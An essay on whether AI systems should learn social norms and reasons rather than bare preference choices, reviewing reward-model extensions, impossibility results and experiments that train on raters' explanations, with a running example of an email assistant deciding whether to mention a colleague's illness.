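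The essay compares two ways judges deal with such cases to two methods for training AI. Ronald Dworkin thought judges should look for the principles that make the best sense of the existing law, which resembles training a model on a written set of principles. If the principle behind the office norm is respect for people's confidences, the assistant might warn the client without naming the colleague. Cass Sunstein emphasised analogies with earlier cases, which people can often agree on without sharing a theory. His approach resembles methods that give a model a collection of decided cases. If the office once told visitors about a flu outbreak, the assistant could treat that as a precedent.

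*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) suggests asking what the people affected by a rule would agree to. On this view, a rule is a stored answer to that question, so that people don't have to work it out each time. But a rule may no longer serve its purpose when circumstances change, as when a sign still reserves a road for emergency vehicles after the emergency is over. The assistant could follow the office norm in ordinary cases and, in the contagious case, consider what the colleague and the client would both accept.

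This flexibility makes the assistant's behaviour harder to predict. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* notes the same trade-off in Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Rules are predictable and easy to check, but they "can lead to poor outcomes when followed rigidly".

### Unjust norms, local norms and power

A system that learns norms accurately may learn bad ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* notes that many norms are inefficient and even widely unpopular. Bicchieri describes how women might all wear a veil that most of them dislike because, like the students who drank to fit in, they misjudge each other's preferences. In one of Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's experiments, agents that began without norms converged on a shared set of them, many of which served no purpose. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suspect that the agents' built-in reluctance to break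 norms was responsible, and note that such reluctance can also stabilise harmful norms.

A system can learn a norm without being committed to following it. An assistant can predict that an office will object to something and still leave a person to decide whether the objection is fair. Private questions, like those about the offensive joke, would also reveal norms that most people dislike. But this means that a model of norms can't be the only thing that guides a system. Even those who want assistants to meet the norms of their role need some way to criticise those norms.

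Norms also vary between groups. Bicchieri's definition allows for this, since a rule is a norm only relative to a population, and a learner can keep separate estimates for each group. Which norms the assistant should follow is less clear when an employee in Osaka writes to a client in Naples on behalf of a firm in Leeds.

The most troubling objection is that sanctions may reflect who has power. Suppose a manager deletes every mention of unpaid overtime from the staff's emails, and the staff are afraid to put it back. The assistant sees consistent corrections and no resistance, and infers a norm against mentioning overtime. The inference is right in one sense, because under Bicchieri's definition a norm can depend on fear of punishment, but the staff may not think the rule has any authority.

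Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games: Spectators vs. Stakeholders*, provide some support for Krupka and Weber's method. They asked dictators, recipients and people with no stake in a dictator game how appropriate each choice was, and the measured norms did not differ by role. The method therefore does not capture only the dictators' point of view. However, these roles existed only for the experiment, and the recipients did not have to work for the dictators afterwards.

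If a developer suspected the manager, they could check whether the staff still leave out the overtime, and still correct each other for mentioning it, when the manager can't see their emails.

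## Can an enlarged reward model account for reasons and norms?

A defender of reward models can agree that staff leave unpaid overtime out of their emails because they fear the manager. A modeller can add a penalty for the manager's anger to the reward function, along with penalties for breaking a norm or betraying a confidence. On this view, the simple Boltzmann model fails because its reward function omits these penalties.

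### Four ways to enlarge the model

The smallest change is to let β, the rationality parameter, differ between kinds of feedback. People probably make fewer mistakes when choosing between two drafts than when writing one. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) estimate β by telling people which reward function to pursue and seeing how well their feedback serves it. In simulations, estimating β worked better than setting it to 1, especially when feedback was very noisy.

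Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a user accidentally deletes a sentence worth 1 unit. Under the model, this slip has a probability of 0.27 if β = 1 but only 0.007 if β = 5, so in the second case the model will probably infer that the user wanted the sentence gone.

Fitting β also helped with some systematic errors, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards, but not with undue optimism. A test with seven people supported the simulations. A fitted β can capture carelessness and difficulty, but not a rule, because β changes only how reliably people pick the better option, not which option is better. Fitting β also requires extra feedback from people pursuing a goal that somebody else has given them.

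A modeller can capture rules by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an act breaks a norm, much as Krupka and Weber did for dictator games. This can explain why people give up money to punish an unfair offer. The modeller needs evidence other than the choices themselves to establish what the norm forbids, and choices at different stakes to estimate the size of the penalty.

To account for promises, consent and changes of mind, a reward function must depend on history. The penalty for mentioning a colleague's illness could then apply only until the colleague consents. The modeller would need a record of such events, but if any of ten things can happen at each of five steps, there are already 100,000 possible histories. Because there are so many, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) doubt in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that a system could learn a reward function over whole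 histories. In practice, someone would have to decide which past events matter.

A modeller can also use several reward functions, or a hard constraint that rules out an option whatever its benefits. Separate scores for candour and loyalty can leave two drafts unranked, as a user might, but the modeller needs ratings on each standard. A hard constraint can imitate a promise that stops a person from weighing convenience. The modeller needs choices made at high stakes to distinguish a constraint from a large penalty, because both lead to the same choices at low stakes.

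### Treating the rater's purpose as a hidden variable

None of these changes helps if one rater reports what they enjoy, another enforces a guideline, and the data don't record who is doing which. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects people's feedback but isn't an input to the reward model. A rater's purpose, income or mood could be hidden context.

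"Distributional Preference Learning" proves that, with unlimited comparisons of random pairs, standard training ranks each answer by how often it beats the others on average, which is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. This ranking doesn't account for how much people care. In the paper's example, a chatbot advises students on applying to college, and most of its users are well off and don't want to read about a grant for poorer students. Answers that leave out the grant can therefore rank higher, even if the poorer students care about it much more.

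Suppose that 80% of users lose 1 unit by reading about the grant and the other 20%, the poorer students, gain 20. Including it then brings an average gain of 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2, yet users vote against it four to one. If the poorer students gained only 2 units, including it would bring an average loss of 0.4, but the votes would be the same. No method that uses only the votes can be right in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that even unlimited comparisons can't always show which answer is better on average.

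Their method, distributional preference learning, detects hidden context by giving each answer a range of possible scores. In one version, answer A has an average score μ_A and a spread σ_A, and

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A measure called r² then gives the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers. The rest comes from something the model can't see.

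Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on an Anthropic dataset in which raters judged half the comparisons for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. In the version above, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the two combined. The method detected the mixture without any data on which question the raters had answered.

This can also make a reward model safer. The researchers tested it on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time. A distributional model that scored each answer near the bottom of its range did so 13.4% of the time and was only slightly less accurate at judging helpfulness (66.2% against 68.2%). The improvement came from using these low scores, since the same model preferred the harmful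 answer 32.1% of the time when it used average scores.

A low r² shows that the model is missing something, which could be a rule, a difference in taste or an incidental factor such as the day of the week. To find out which, a developer would have to record each rater's purpose or ask people two different questions about the same pair of answers.

### Why behaviour can't separate values from errors

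With enough of these additions, a reward model could fit almost any feedback, but a good fit doesn't show that its reward function matches what people value. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a hypothetical observer who knows what a person would do in every situation. The observer wants to split this behaviour into a reward function, which represents what the person values, and a *planner*, which represents how the person acts on those values, including any mistakes.

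Suppose a user always deletes mentions of a colleague's illness. At least three pairs fit.

| What the user values | How the user acts on it |
|---|---|
| Keeping confidences | Picks the best option |
| Betraying confidences | Picks the worst option |
| Nothing at all | Deletes such sentences whatever their values |

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function fits every pattern of behaviour, given a suitable planner. One can always define a planner that produces the observed behaviour regardless of the reward.

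Preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out the silly ones. If we measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, the second row is about as simple as the first, because it only reverses the values and then reverses the planner. All three rows are close to the simplest explanations possible. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that a realistic account of a person would be longer, since it would have to include facts such as how far an irrelevant number changes what they will pay for chocolate, and why it affects wine differently.

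They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what people value or how they go wrong, and that behaviour alone can't supply these assumptions. The Boltzmann formula is one such assumption. In their calibration, Ghosal and colleagues replace part of it with a known reward function, but they then have to assume that people pursue the goal they have been given.

Models based on reasons or norms have the same problem. The proof doesn't depend on reward being a number, so it still holds if a list of reasons or norms replaces the reward. The user who deletes the sentence might do so because they believe in keeping confidences, or because they believe the firm requires disclosure and they always break its rules. Asking the user helps only if we assume that people usually mean what they say. That assumption is sensible, and people make similar ones about each other every day, but like the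 Boltzmann formula, it doesn't come from observation alone.

### What Markov rewards cannot express

A different objection is that some rules can't be written as a reward function. In reinforcement learning, rewards are usually *Markov*, meaning they depend on the current situation, the action and perhaps the next situation, but not on anything earlier.

Suppose two colleagues are ill, and an assistant writes an email about each. The office has a norm of equal treatment, so the assistant may mention both illnesses or neither, but not just one. Let *a* be the reward for mentioning the first illness and *b* the reward for mentioning the second, with 0 for leaving either out. Mentioning neither must be better than mentioning only the first, so 0 > *a*. But mentioning both must be better than mentioning only the second, so *a* + *b* > *b*, which means *a* > 0. No value of *a* satisfies both conditions.

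Abel and colleagues prove that Markov rewards can't express some tasks of this kind. In one of their examples, a robot on a grid may go in any direction as long as it always goes in the same one. They also generated random sets of acceptable behaviours in small environments, and in nearly every setting they tried, Markov rewards couldn't express some of the sets. Even when a reward function can express a task in each of two environments, there may be no single function that works in both.

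Including more in the description of the situation solves the problem of the two emails. If the second situation includes what the assistant wrote in the first email, the reward can be 1 for treating the second colleague the same way as the first and 0 otherwise. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out that Abel and colleagues' restrictions apply to rewards that use the same description of the situation as the environment. Adding the earlier email redescribes the situation, like distinguishing taking the last apple from taking one of two.

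A reward model can also be enlarged by using several scores instead of one. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that some combination of Markov rewards picks out any set of acceptable behaviours of the kind Abel and colleagues studied. The impossibility result is therefore a good argument against a small reward function, but not against an enlarged one. Abel and colleagues also provide an efficient way to check whether a Markov reward can express a given task, but to use it a developer has to specify which behaviours are acceptable, which requires already knowing the rule.

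### What a single total leaves out

A reward function may be able to express a rule and still be a poor way to store it. Jahn and colleagues, who designed the GRACE architecture, describe a "flattening problem" in systems that combine goals with moral and legal requirements in a single function.

Suppose a reward model gives an email a score of −7 for mentioning the colleague's illness. This could be a gain of 3 for winning an extension minus 10 for betraying a confidence, or a flat penalty for medical details. If the colleague consents, the score should rise to 3 in the first case and stay at −7 in the second. The total doesn't show which consideration outweighed which, so we can't tell from it what should happen when one no longer applies.

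Jahn and colleagues list four problems with flattening reasons. People can't see the grounds for a decision, the system may behave badly in unfamiliar situations, those it affects can't identify a specific reason or priority to challenge, and testers have to check the whole system at once. GRACE avoids flattening by keeping reasons as separate rules and recording which take priority.

Designers could respond by storing the parts of the reward separately and making some penalties larger than any possible benefit. If no extension is worth more than 20 units, a penalty of 21 for betrayal gives confidentiality strict priority. Jahn and colleagues think that flattening persists even when a system optimises several dimensions, because duties and goals call for different kinds of reasoning. This argument is less convincing than their objection to a single total. A reward function with labelled parts,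 conditions for when each part applies, and a fixed order of priority would preserve most of what they want. But it would also have most of the structure of a theory of reasons. An ordinary reward model outputs one number and has none of that structure.

There is little evidence yet about which design works better, because the full evaluation of GRACE is still to come and each kind of robot had advantages in Dargasz's experiments.

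### When a rule becomes a price

An assistant that receives a fixed penalty for breaking a rule will break it whenever the benefit exceeds the penalty. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) gives a well-known example of people who seem to have started treating a rule this way.

They studied ten private daycare centres in Haifa for 20 weeks in 1998. Parents were supposed to collect their children by four o'clock, and when they were late, a teacher had to wait. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) for arriving more than ten minutes late. They dropped it twelve weeks later. These are the average numbers of late pick-ups per centre per week:

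| | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

A model that simply adds the fine to the other drawbacks of being late predicts fewer late pick-ups, but the number doubled. One explanation is that parents had seen the teacher's help as a kindness they shouldn't exploit, and the fine turned it into a service they could buy. It is harder to explain why they didn't go back to their old habits once the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest a further norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity", but admit that using three norms to explain three facts isn't ideal.

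Gneezy and Rustichini's other explanation involves no norms. Suppose a parent initially thinks there is a 2% chance that being late will lose the child their place, which is worth 1,000 shekels to the parent. The expected cost of being late is 20 shekels. If the parent concludes from the fine that nothing worse will happen, being late costs only the 10-shekel fine, and once the fine ends it costs nothing. An enlarged reward model that includes parents' beliefs can therefore account for the results, and Gneezy and Rustichini say they can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

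*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) found the same pattern in another ten centres, where late pick-ups rose further after the fine ended. Both explanations can account for these results too. The size of the original effect is a little uncertain, because a draft of the first paper, *A Fine is a Price* (1998), lists a seventh centre with a fine, where lateness hardly changed. The published version reports that two centres had incomplete records. Including the seventh centre would lower the average during the fine from 16.4 to 14.9, still far above 8. The effect may not be general, since people in later survey experiments said a fine would make them more punctual.

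The analogy with feedback is also limited. The parents were responding to a penalty, not judging anyone's behaviour or training an AI, and a much larger fine would presumably have worked. But in both cases, attaching a price to a rule can change what people think the rule means. If a developer pays raters a bonus for each violation they report, the raters might stop asking whether a report is fair.

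### Tests that could separate the models

A modeller can usually find a reward function that fits a result after seeing it, so a fair test would require both sides to predict the results in advance. Four kinds of test look promising, and researchers have already run parts of them.

The first is to raise the stakes. A developer could fit each model to emails in which disclosure brings a small benefit, then see which predicts what users do when the benefit is much larger. The effect of higher stakes in ultimatum games favours a penalty over an absolute rule, as does the success of Krupka and Weber's model across several games. But nobody in those games had made a promise, so the results can't show whether an exclusionary reason would hold.

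Another test is to remove the reason, for example by having the colleague consent to disclosure. A reward model can predict the user's response only if someone has made consent one of its inputs. Treiman and colleagues came close to this test when they told people that an AI was no longer learning from their answers. But the offers were still unfair, so people who kept rejecting them may have had a reason to.

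Researchers have most thoroughly tested what happens when the wording of the question changes. Balagopalan and colleagues, for example, got different labels when they asked about the rule than when they asked about the facts. A reward model can predict this difference if it takes the question as an input, but not if it ignores the question. The result therefore rules out the simpler model without showing that people reason in terms of norms. A harder test would be to fit the enlarged reward model and a norm-based model to answers about some rules and see which better predicts the effect of the wording for a new rule.

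The last test compares people's choices with their justifications by changing the fact a rater's explanation relied on and seeing whether the rater's next choice changes too. Wu's experiment with switched answers covered only part of this, because it compared explanations only with choices raters had already made.

For a fair comparison, both models should have access to the explanations. Otherwise, the model of reasons would have an advantage from better data rather than a better theory. If a reward model with "the colleague spoke in confidence" among its inputs predicted later choices as well as the model of reasons did, the remaining case for explicit reasons would be that people can read and correct them.

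## Do AI systems learn better from reasons and rules than from bare choices?

A direct way to test whether explanations help is to train on the same feedback twice, once with people's explanations and once without. Comparing the robots that learned rules from a judge with those that learned from rewards can't show this, because the two groups received different feedback. Several teams have come closer to this test with language models, using comments that raters wrote about their own choices. Their results conflict, partly because few of the teams changed only the explanations.

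### From raters' reasons to a constitution

Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, used raters' reasons to write a constitution, a list of principles for training a model. They began with an example of how a bare choice can mislead. A user tells a chatbot, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both answers politely ask what this means, and the rater prefers the longer one. The rater explained that the shorter answer was a little snarky and that its request to rephrase the question in English seemed dismissive. Someone who saw only the choice would naturally conclude that the rater liked detail.

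Their method has four steps:

1. **Collect.** A language model rewrites each rater's explanation as one or more general principles. The explanations come from HelpSteer2, a public dataset of comparisons between AI answers.
2. **Group.** Software puts principles with similar meanings together.
3. **Summarise.** A language model merges the five most typical principles in each group into one.
4. **Apply and select.** For each comparison in the data, a language model picks the answer that better fits the principle, or abstains if the principle is irrelevant. The principle's score is the number of correct predictions divided by the number of relevant comparisons plus 9.

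Adding 9 to the denominator lowers the scores of principles that rarely apply. A principle that is right in 9 of the 10 cases where it applies scores 9/19, or 0.47, while one that is right in 700 of 1,000 scores 700/1,009, or 0.69.

The constitution combined the five best principles with five from PRISM, in which people had described how AI should behave in general before they chatted with any model. For comparison, Bell and colleagues built a second constitution with an earlier method, Inverse Constitutional AI, in which a language model infers the principles behind the HelpSteer2 choices without the raters' reasons.

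When 51 people in the US compared the two constitutions, 41 preferred the new one for their own use and 10 preferred the baseline. On moral grounding, 43 chose the new one and 2 chose the baseline. But another 50 people, who rated the principles one at a time, agreed with both sets about equally (4.44 out of 5 for the new principles and 4.57 for the baseline). They also rated the baseline principles fairer, at 4.33 compared with 4.08.

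Bell and colleagues conclude that a constitution is more than the sum of its parts. A simpler explanation is that the new constitution covered more topics. All ten baseline principles concern style and helpfulness, such as using clear paragraphs, while the new constitution also tells the AI to be impartial and avoid harmful information. All 70 comments that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured the new constitution. These concerns were much more common in PRISM's general statements than in the raters' reasons from HelpSteer2. For example, words related to fairness appeared in 11.5% of the statements and 0.7% of the reasons. People may therefore have liked the principles drawn from the general statements, not those drawn from the reasons. Testing a constitution built from the reasons alone would have separated the two effects.

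The same problem affects the models that Bell and colleagues trained on each constitution. The two models scored almost the same on tests of general knowledge (62.4% and 62.1%) and social bias. On 100 provocative prompts, the researchers judged that 11% of answers from the model with the new constitution contained harmful or violent suggestions, compared with 37% for the baseline. A principle against harmful information could produce this large improvement even if no one had explained a choice.

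Leading developers also give their models more than rules. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 gives reasons for how Claude should act and keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a document with background values as well as explicit rules. These documents reflect what the companies expect to work, but they are not evidence that a model learns better this way than from rules alone.

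### The same choices with and without reasons

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) ran a cleaner comparison in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. They trained versions of a large language model on 6,766 pairs of answers that people had compared. One version learned to write the raters' justifications and then state the choice, and another learned to state only the choice. They also trained ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models. They tested all of these models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons, each with one answer marked correct.

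| What the model learned to produce | Overall | Hard chat questions | Maths and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justification, then choice | 88.1 | 82.2 | 84.9 |
| Choice only | 90.0 | 80.0 | 90.9 |
| One score per answer (Bradley-Terry) | 91.5 | 80.3 | 97.9 |

Learning the justifications lowered the overall score by about two points. A more elaborate reward model, which also used ratings and the strength of each preference, scored 94.1. The researchers suspect that a model learns why one answer is better more effectively when it infers the reasons itself than when it copies people's explanations.

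In the table, the justifications lowered scores mainly in maths and code, where remarks about everyday answers are probably of little help. They raised scores slightly on hard chat questions, which the researchers consider closest to their training data. Using up to three raters' justifications for each pair also worked better than using one (88.1 against 86.1). Wang, Bukharin and colleagues caution that a larger dataset or more structured explanations could give a different result.

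A newer method checks a model's reasons against people's. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies reward models that write a critique of two answers before choosing between them. Such a model can choose the right answer even when its critique is wrong, since guessing would be right half the time. In 26% of the cases where Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the same answer as people, its critique did not match theirs.

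The researchers gave their reward model 1 point for a correct choice and a bonus if its critique also matched the main points of a person's critique. Most of their data had no human critiques, so they trained a second model to predict the bonus. Across seven benchmarks, the reward model averaged 63.4% with the bonus and 61.6% without it, and the bonus improved its score on every benchmark. They then used both versions to train chatbots. Four AI judges preferred the chatbot trained with the bonus version in 52% of comparisons and the other in 39%, with the rest tied.

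This is good evidence that human critiques can help. But when the team gave the bonus only where human critiques existed, without predicting it elsewhere, the reward model did worse than with no bonus at all. Even the improved model did no better than simpler, ordinary reward models of about the same size, which averaged between 66% and 69% on the same benchmarks, though other teams had trained those models on different data.

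### Explanations written by a machine

Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, reported larger gains. They changed direct preference optimization so that the model learns to explain each choice as well as to favour the preferred answer. Training maximises

log P(preferred answer beats the other) + γ × log P(explanation | question, answers, choice)

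where γ sets how much the explanation counts. On one dataset, a model trained on 3,000 pairs with explanations did about as well as one trained on 9,000 pairs without them. Each beat a model with no preference training about 60% of the time. In direct comparisons, the model trained with explanations beat the one trained without them more than 60% of the time at best. GPT-4o, another language model, judged the answers.

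However, a language model wrote the explanations after seeing which answer was preferred. It had no access to anyone's actual reasons, so the gain can't come from learning why people chose what they chose. The extra text may have steered the trained model toward general qualities such as brevity. On the same dataset, the trained model's answers averaged 364 characters, compared with 2,021 after ordinary training.

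The content of the explanations still mattered. When Just and colleagues shuffled them so that each was paired with a different question, the resulting model won fewer than 1% of comparisons against a model trained on the originals. A model trained on explanations that reversed the original meaning won 10%. Training on careless reasons could therefore produce a much worse model than training on good ones, which matters because people sometimes invent reasons for choices they never made.

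### Turning comments into standards

Researchers can extract the standards that explanations mention instead of copying the explanations. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) did this with a dataset of 40,821 pairs of answers on which more than 7,000 people had commented. A language model turned each comment into yes-or-no judgments, such as "readability of code: no", and had to cite the words that supported each one. Three volunteers checked 126 of these judgments, and the majority agreed with 89% of them.

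The researchers then trained a reward model to predict whether an answer meets a given standard. Its score for an answer is

log P(yes) − log P(no)

They compared it with a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same questions and answers.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| Trained on one standard, helpfulness | 79.9 | 71.4 |
| Trained on many standards, tested only on accuracy | 81.9 | 70.9 |
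| Trained on many standards, tested on a suitable one for each type of question | 83.6 | 76.3 |

The full system beat Bradley-Terry by 7.4 points on JudgeBench, but by only 2.0 points when it had to judge every answer by accuracy. Most of the lead therefore came from the researchers telling the model which standard to apply. This is an advantage of written standards, because nobody can give an ordinary reward model such an instruction. But the lead doesn't show that the model learned much more from the comments than Bradley-Terry learned from the choices. The lead on RM-Bench shrank less, from 5.1 points to 3.4.

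OpenAI tried to turn people's explanations into rules for its own models. In its 2025 study of public preferences, participants explained their rankings and wrote criteria for a good answer. OpenAI then looked for changes to its Model Spec in two ways. In one, an AI model studied disagreements between participants and the Spec, proposed changes, and kept those that brought the Spec closer to the participants' rankings. In the other, a researcher proposed changes, and an AI model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them.

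The researcher noticed that participants would value attention to indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automated process missed this. Both processes used the explanations, so comparing them doesn't show what the explanations added. OpenAI also did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

The follow-up dataset, CoVal, includes 986 questions and about 15,000 criteria. Hitzig and colleagues tested whether the criteria could predict people's choices between new answers. They recruited 982 people, including 297 who had not taken part before, to rank three answers to each of up to 20 questions. People preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time. When the researchers averaged everyone's rankings, the criteria correctly predicted the order of about three quarters of the pairs of answers.

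Random guessing would score 50%, so the criteria captured something that mattered to people. But the researchers did not test a reward model trained on the original rankings, and it might have predicted the new rankings just as well. The result can't show that criteria are better than choices, though criteria do have the advantage that a developer can read them and object to them.

### What summaries leave out

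CoVal also shows how a summary can remove a disagreement. On the question about the manager who wanted to avoid hiring women, the full dataset includes one criterion calling for a moral objection and another calling for a neutral tone. A shorter version, which retains up to four highly rated and compatible criteria per question, drops both. It still includes a criterion to challenge sexist stereotypes, but a developer who read only this version wouldn't know that people had wanted both a moral objection and a neutral tone, which were hard to combine.

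The shorter version predicted the average ranking as well as the full one (76% of pairs, compared with 75%), so a developer who judged them only on prediction would have no reason to keep the disagreement.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues filtered their data for agreement too. They kept a standard only if everyone else who commented on the answer had mentioned something similar. This reduced about 1.2 million standards to 100,000. If only one of three raters knew that a mushroom had a poisonous lookalike, the filter would probably discard that rater's most important comment. Still, the filter seems to have helped on the benchmarks, since loosening it lowered the JudgeBench score from 76.3 to 72.3. JudgeBench mostly tests whether answers are correct, and agreement is better evidence of correctness than of how an assistant should handle a moral dispute.

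Even a carefully chosen set of principles leaves some cases undecided. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) discusses work by Buyl and colleagues, who found that in much alignment data the relevant principles conflict or none of them settles the choice. Somebody then has to decide which principle takes priority. If a developer removes the conflicts from the list in advance, whoever wrote the list has already made some of those decisions, possibly without noticing.

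### Predicting choices can hide the value of a reason

Several of these projects measure success by agreement with further preferences. Bell and colleagues select principles that predict the original choices, then ask people which constitution they prefer. OpenAI's automated process favours rules that reproduce rankings. These tests are sensible for a developer who wants to please raters, but they can't show that reasons are better to learn than choices, because they treat a reason as useful only if it helps predict what someone will choose.

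Such a test could miss whether a system has learned the reason behind a judgment. In an invented example, a developer tests two email assistants on 100 drafts that mention a colleague's illness. The colleague has consented to disclosure in 5 cases and not in the other 95. The first assistant has learned to object to every mention of illness. It judges 98% of the cases without consent correctly and all 5 cases with consent incorrectly, so it scores 93.1% overall. The second has learned to object when a mention would break the colleague's confidence, but it applies this reason less reliably and is right 92% of the time in both kinds of case. The developer would choose the first assistant, although it is wrong every time the colleague has consented and the reason to object no longer applies.

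Benchmarks with correct answers avoid part of this problem, because raters' opinions don't affect whether a maths solution is right. But these benchmarks can't test whether an assistant has understood why someone made a value judgment. To test that, the developer would need to report results separately for cases where the usual reason no longer applies.

### Feedback on the AI's reasoning

*Rationalize* (Dasgupta, Battula and colleagues, 2026) suggests that an AI system lay out parts of its reasoning, such as its purpose, evidence, assumptions and conclusions. Users could then give *element-referenced feedback*, which is more precise because it identifies the part that is wrong.

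Suppose the email assistant says it mentioned the illness because it assumed the client needed to know what caused the delay. The assistant would learn more if the user marked that assumption as wrong than if the user deleted the sentence, since the correction could also apply to delays caused by a colleague's divorce or a failed computer. The user might instead accept the assumption but object that the assistant overlooked the consequences for the colleague, which would call for a different change.

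Nobody has shown that feedback on an assistant's reasoning works better than a thumbs-down. *Rationalize* is a conceptual workshop paper with no experiment. Researchers could give two groups of users the same email drafts, have one group delete sentences and the other mark faults in the reasoning, and then test the two resulting assistants on new emails.

Such a test would also need to check whether the assistant's stated reasoning influenced what it wrote. If the assistant would have mentioned the illness even without its assumption, correcting that assumption might improve only the explanation it gives next time. Gemini's critiques often didn't match people's even when it made the same choice, so a model's explanation can be a poor guide to whether its choice is right.
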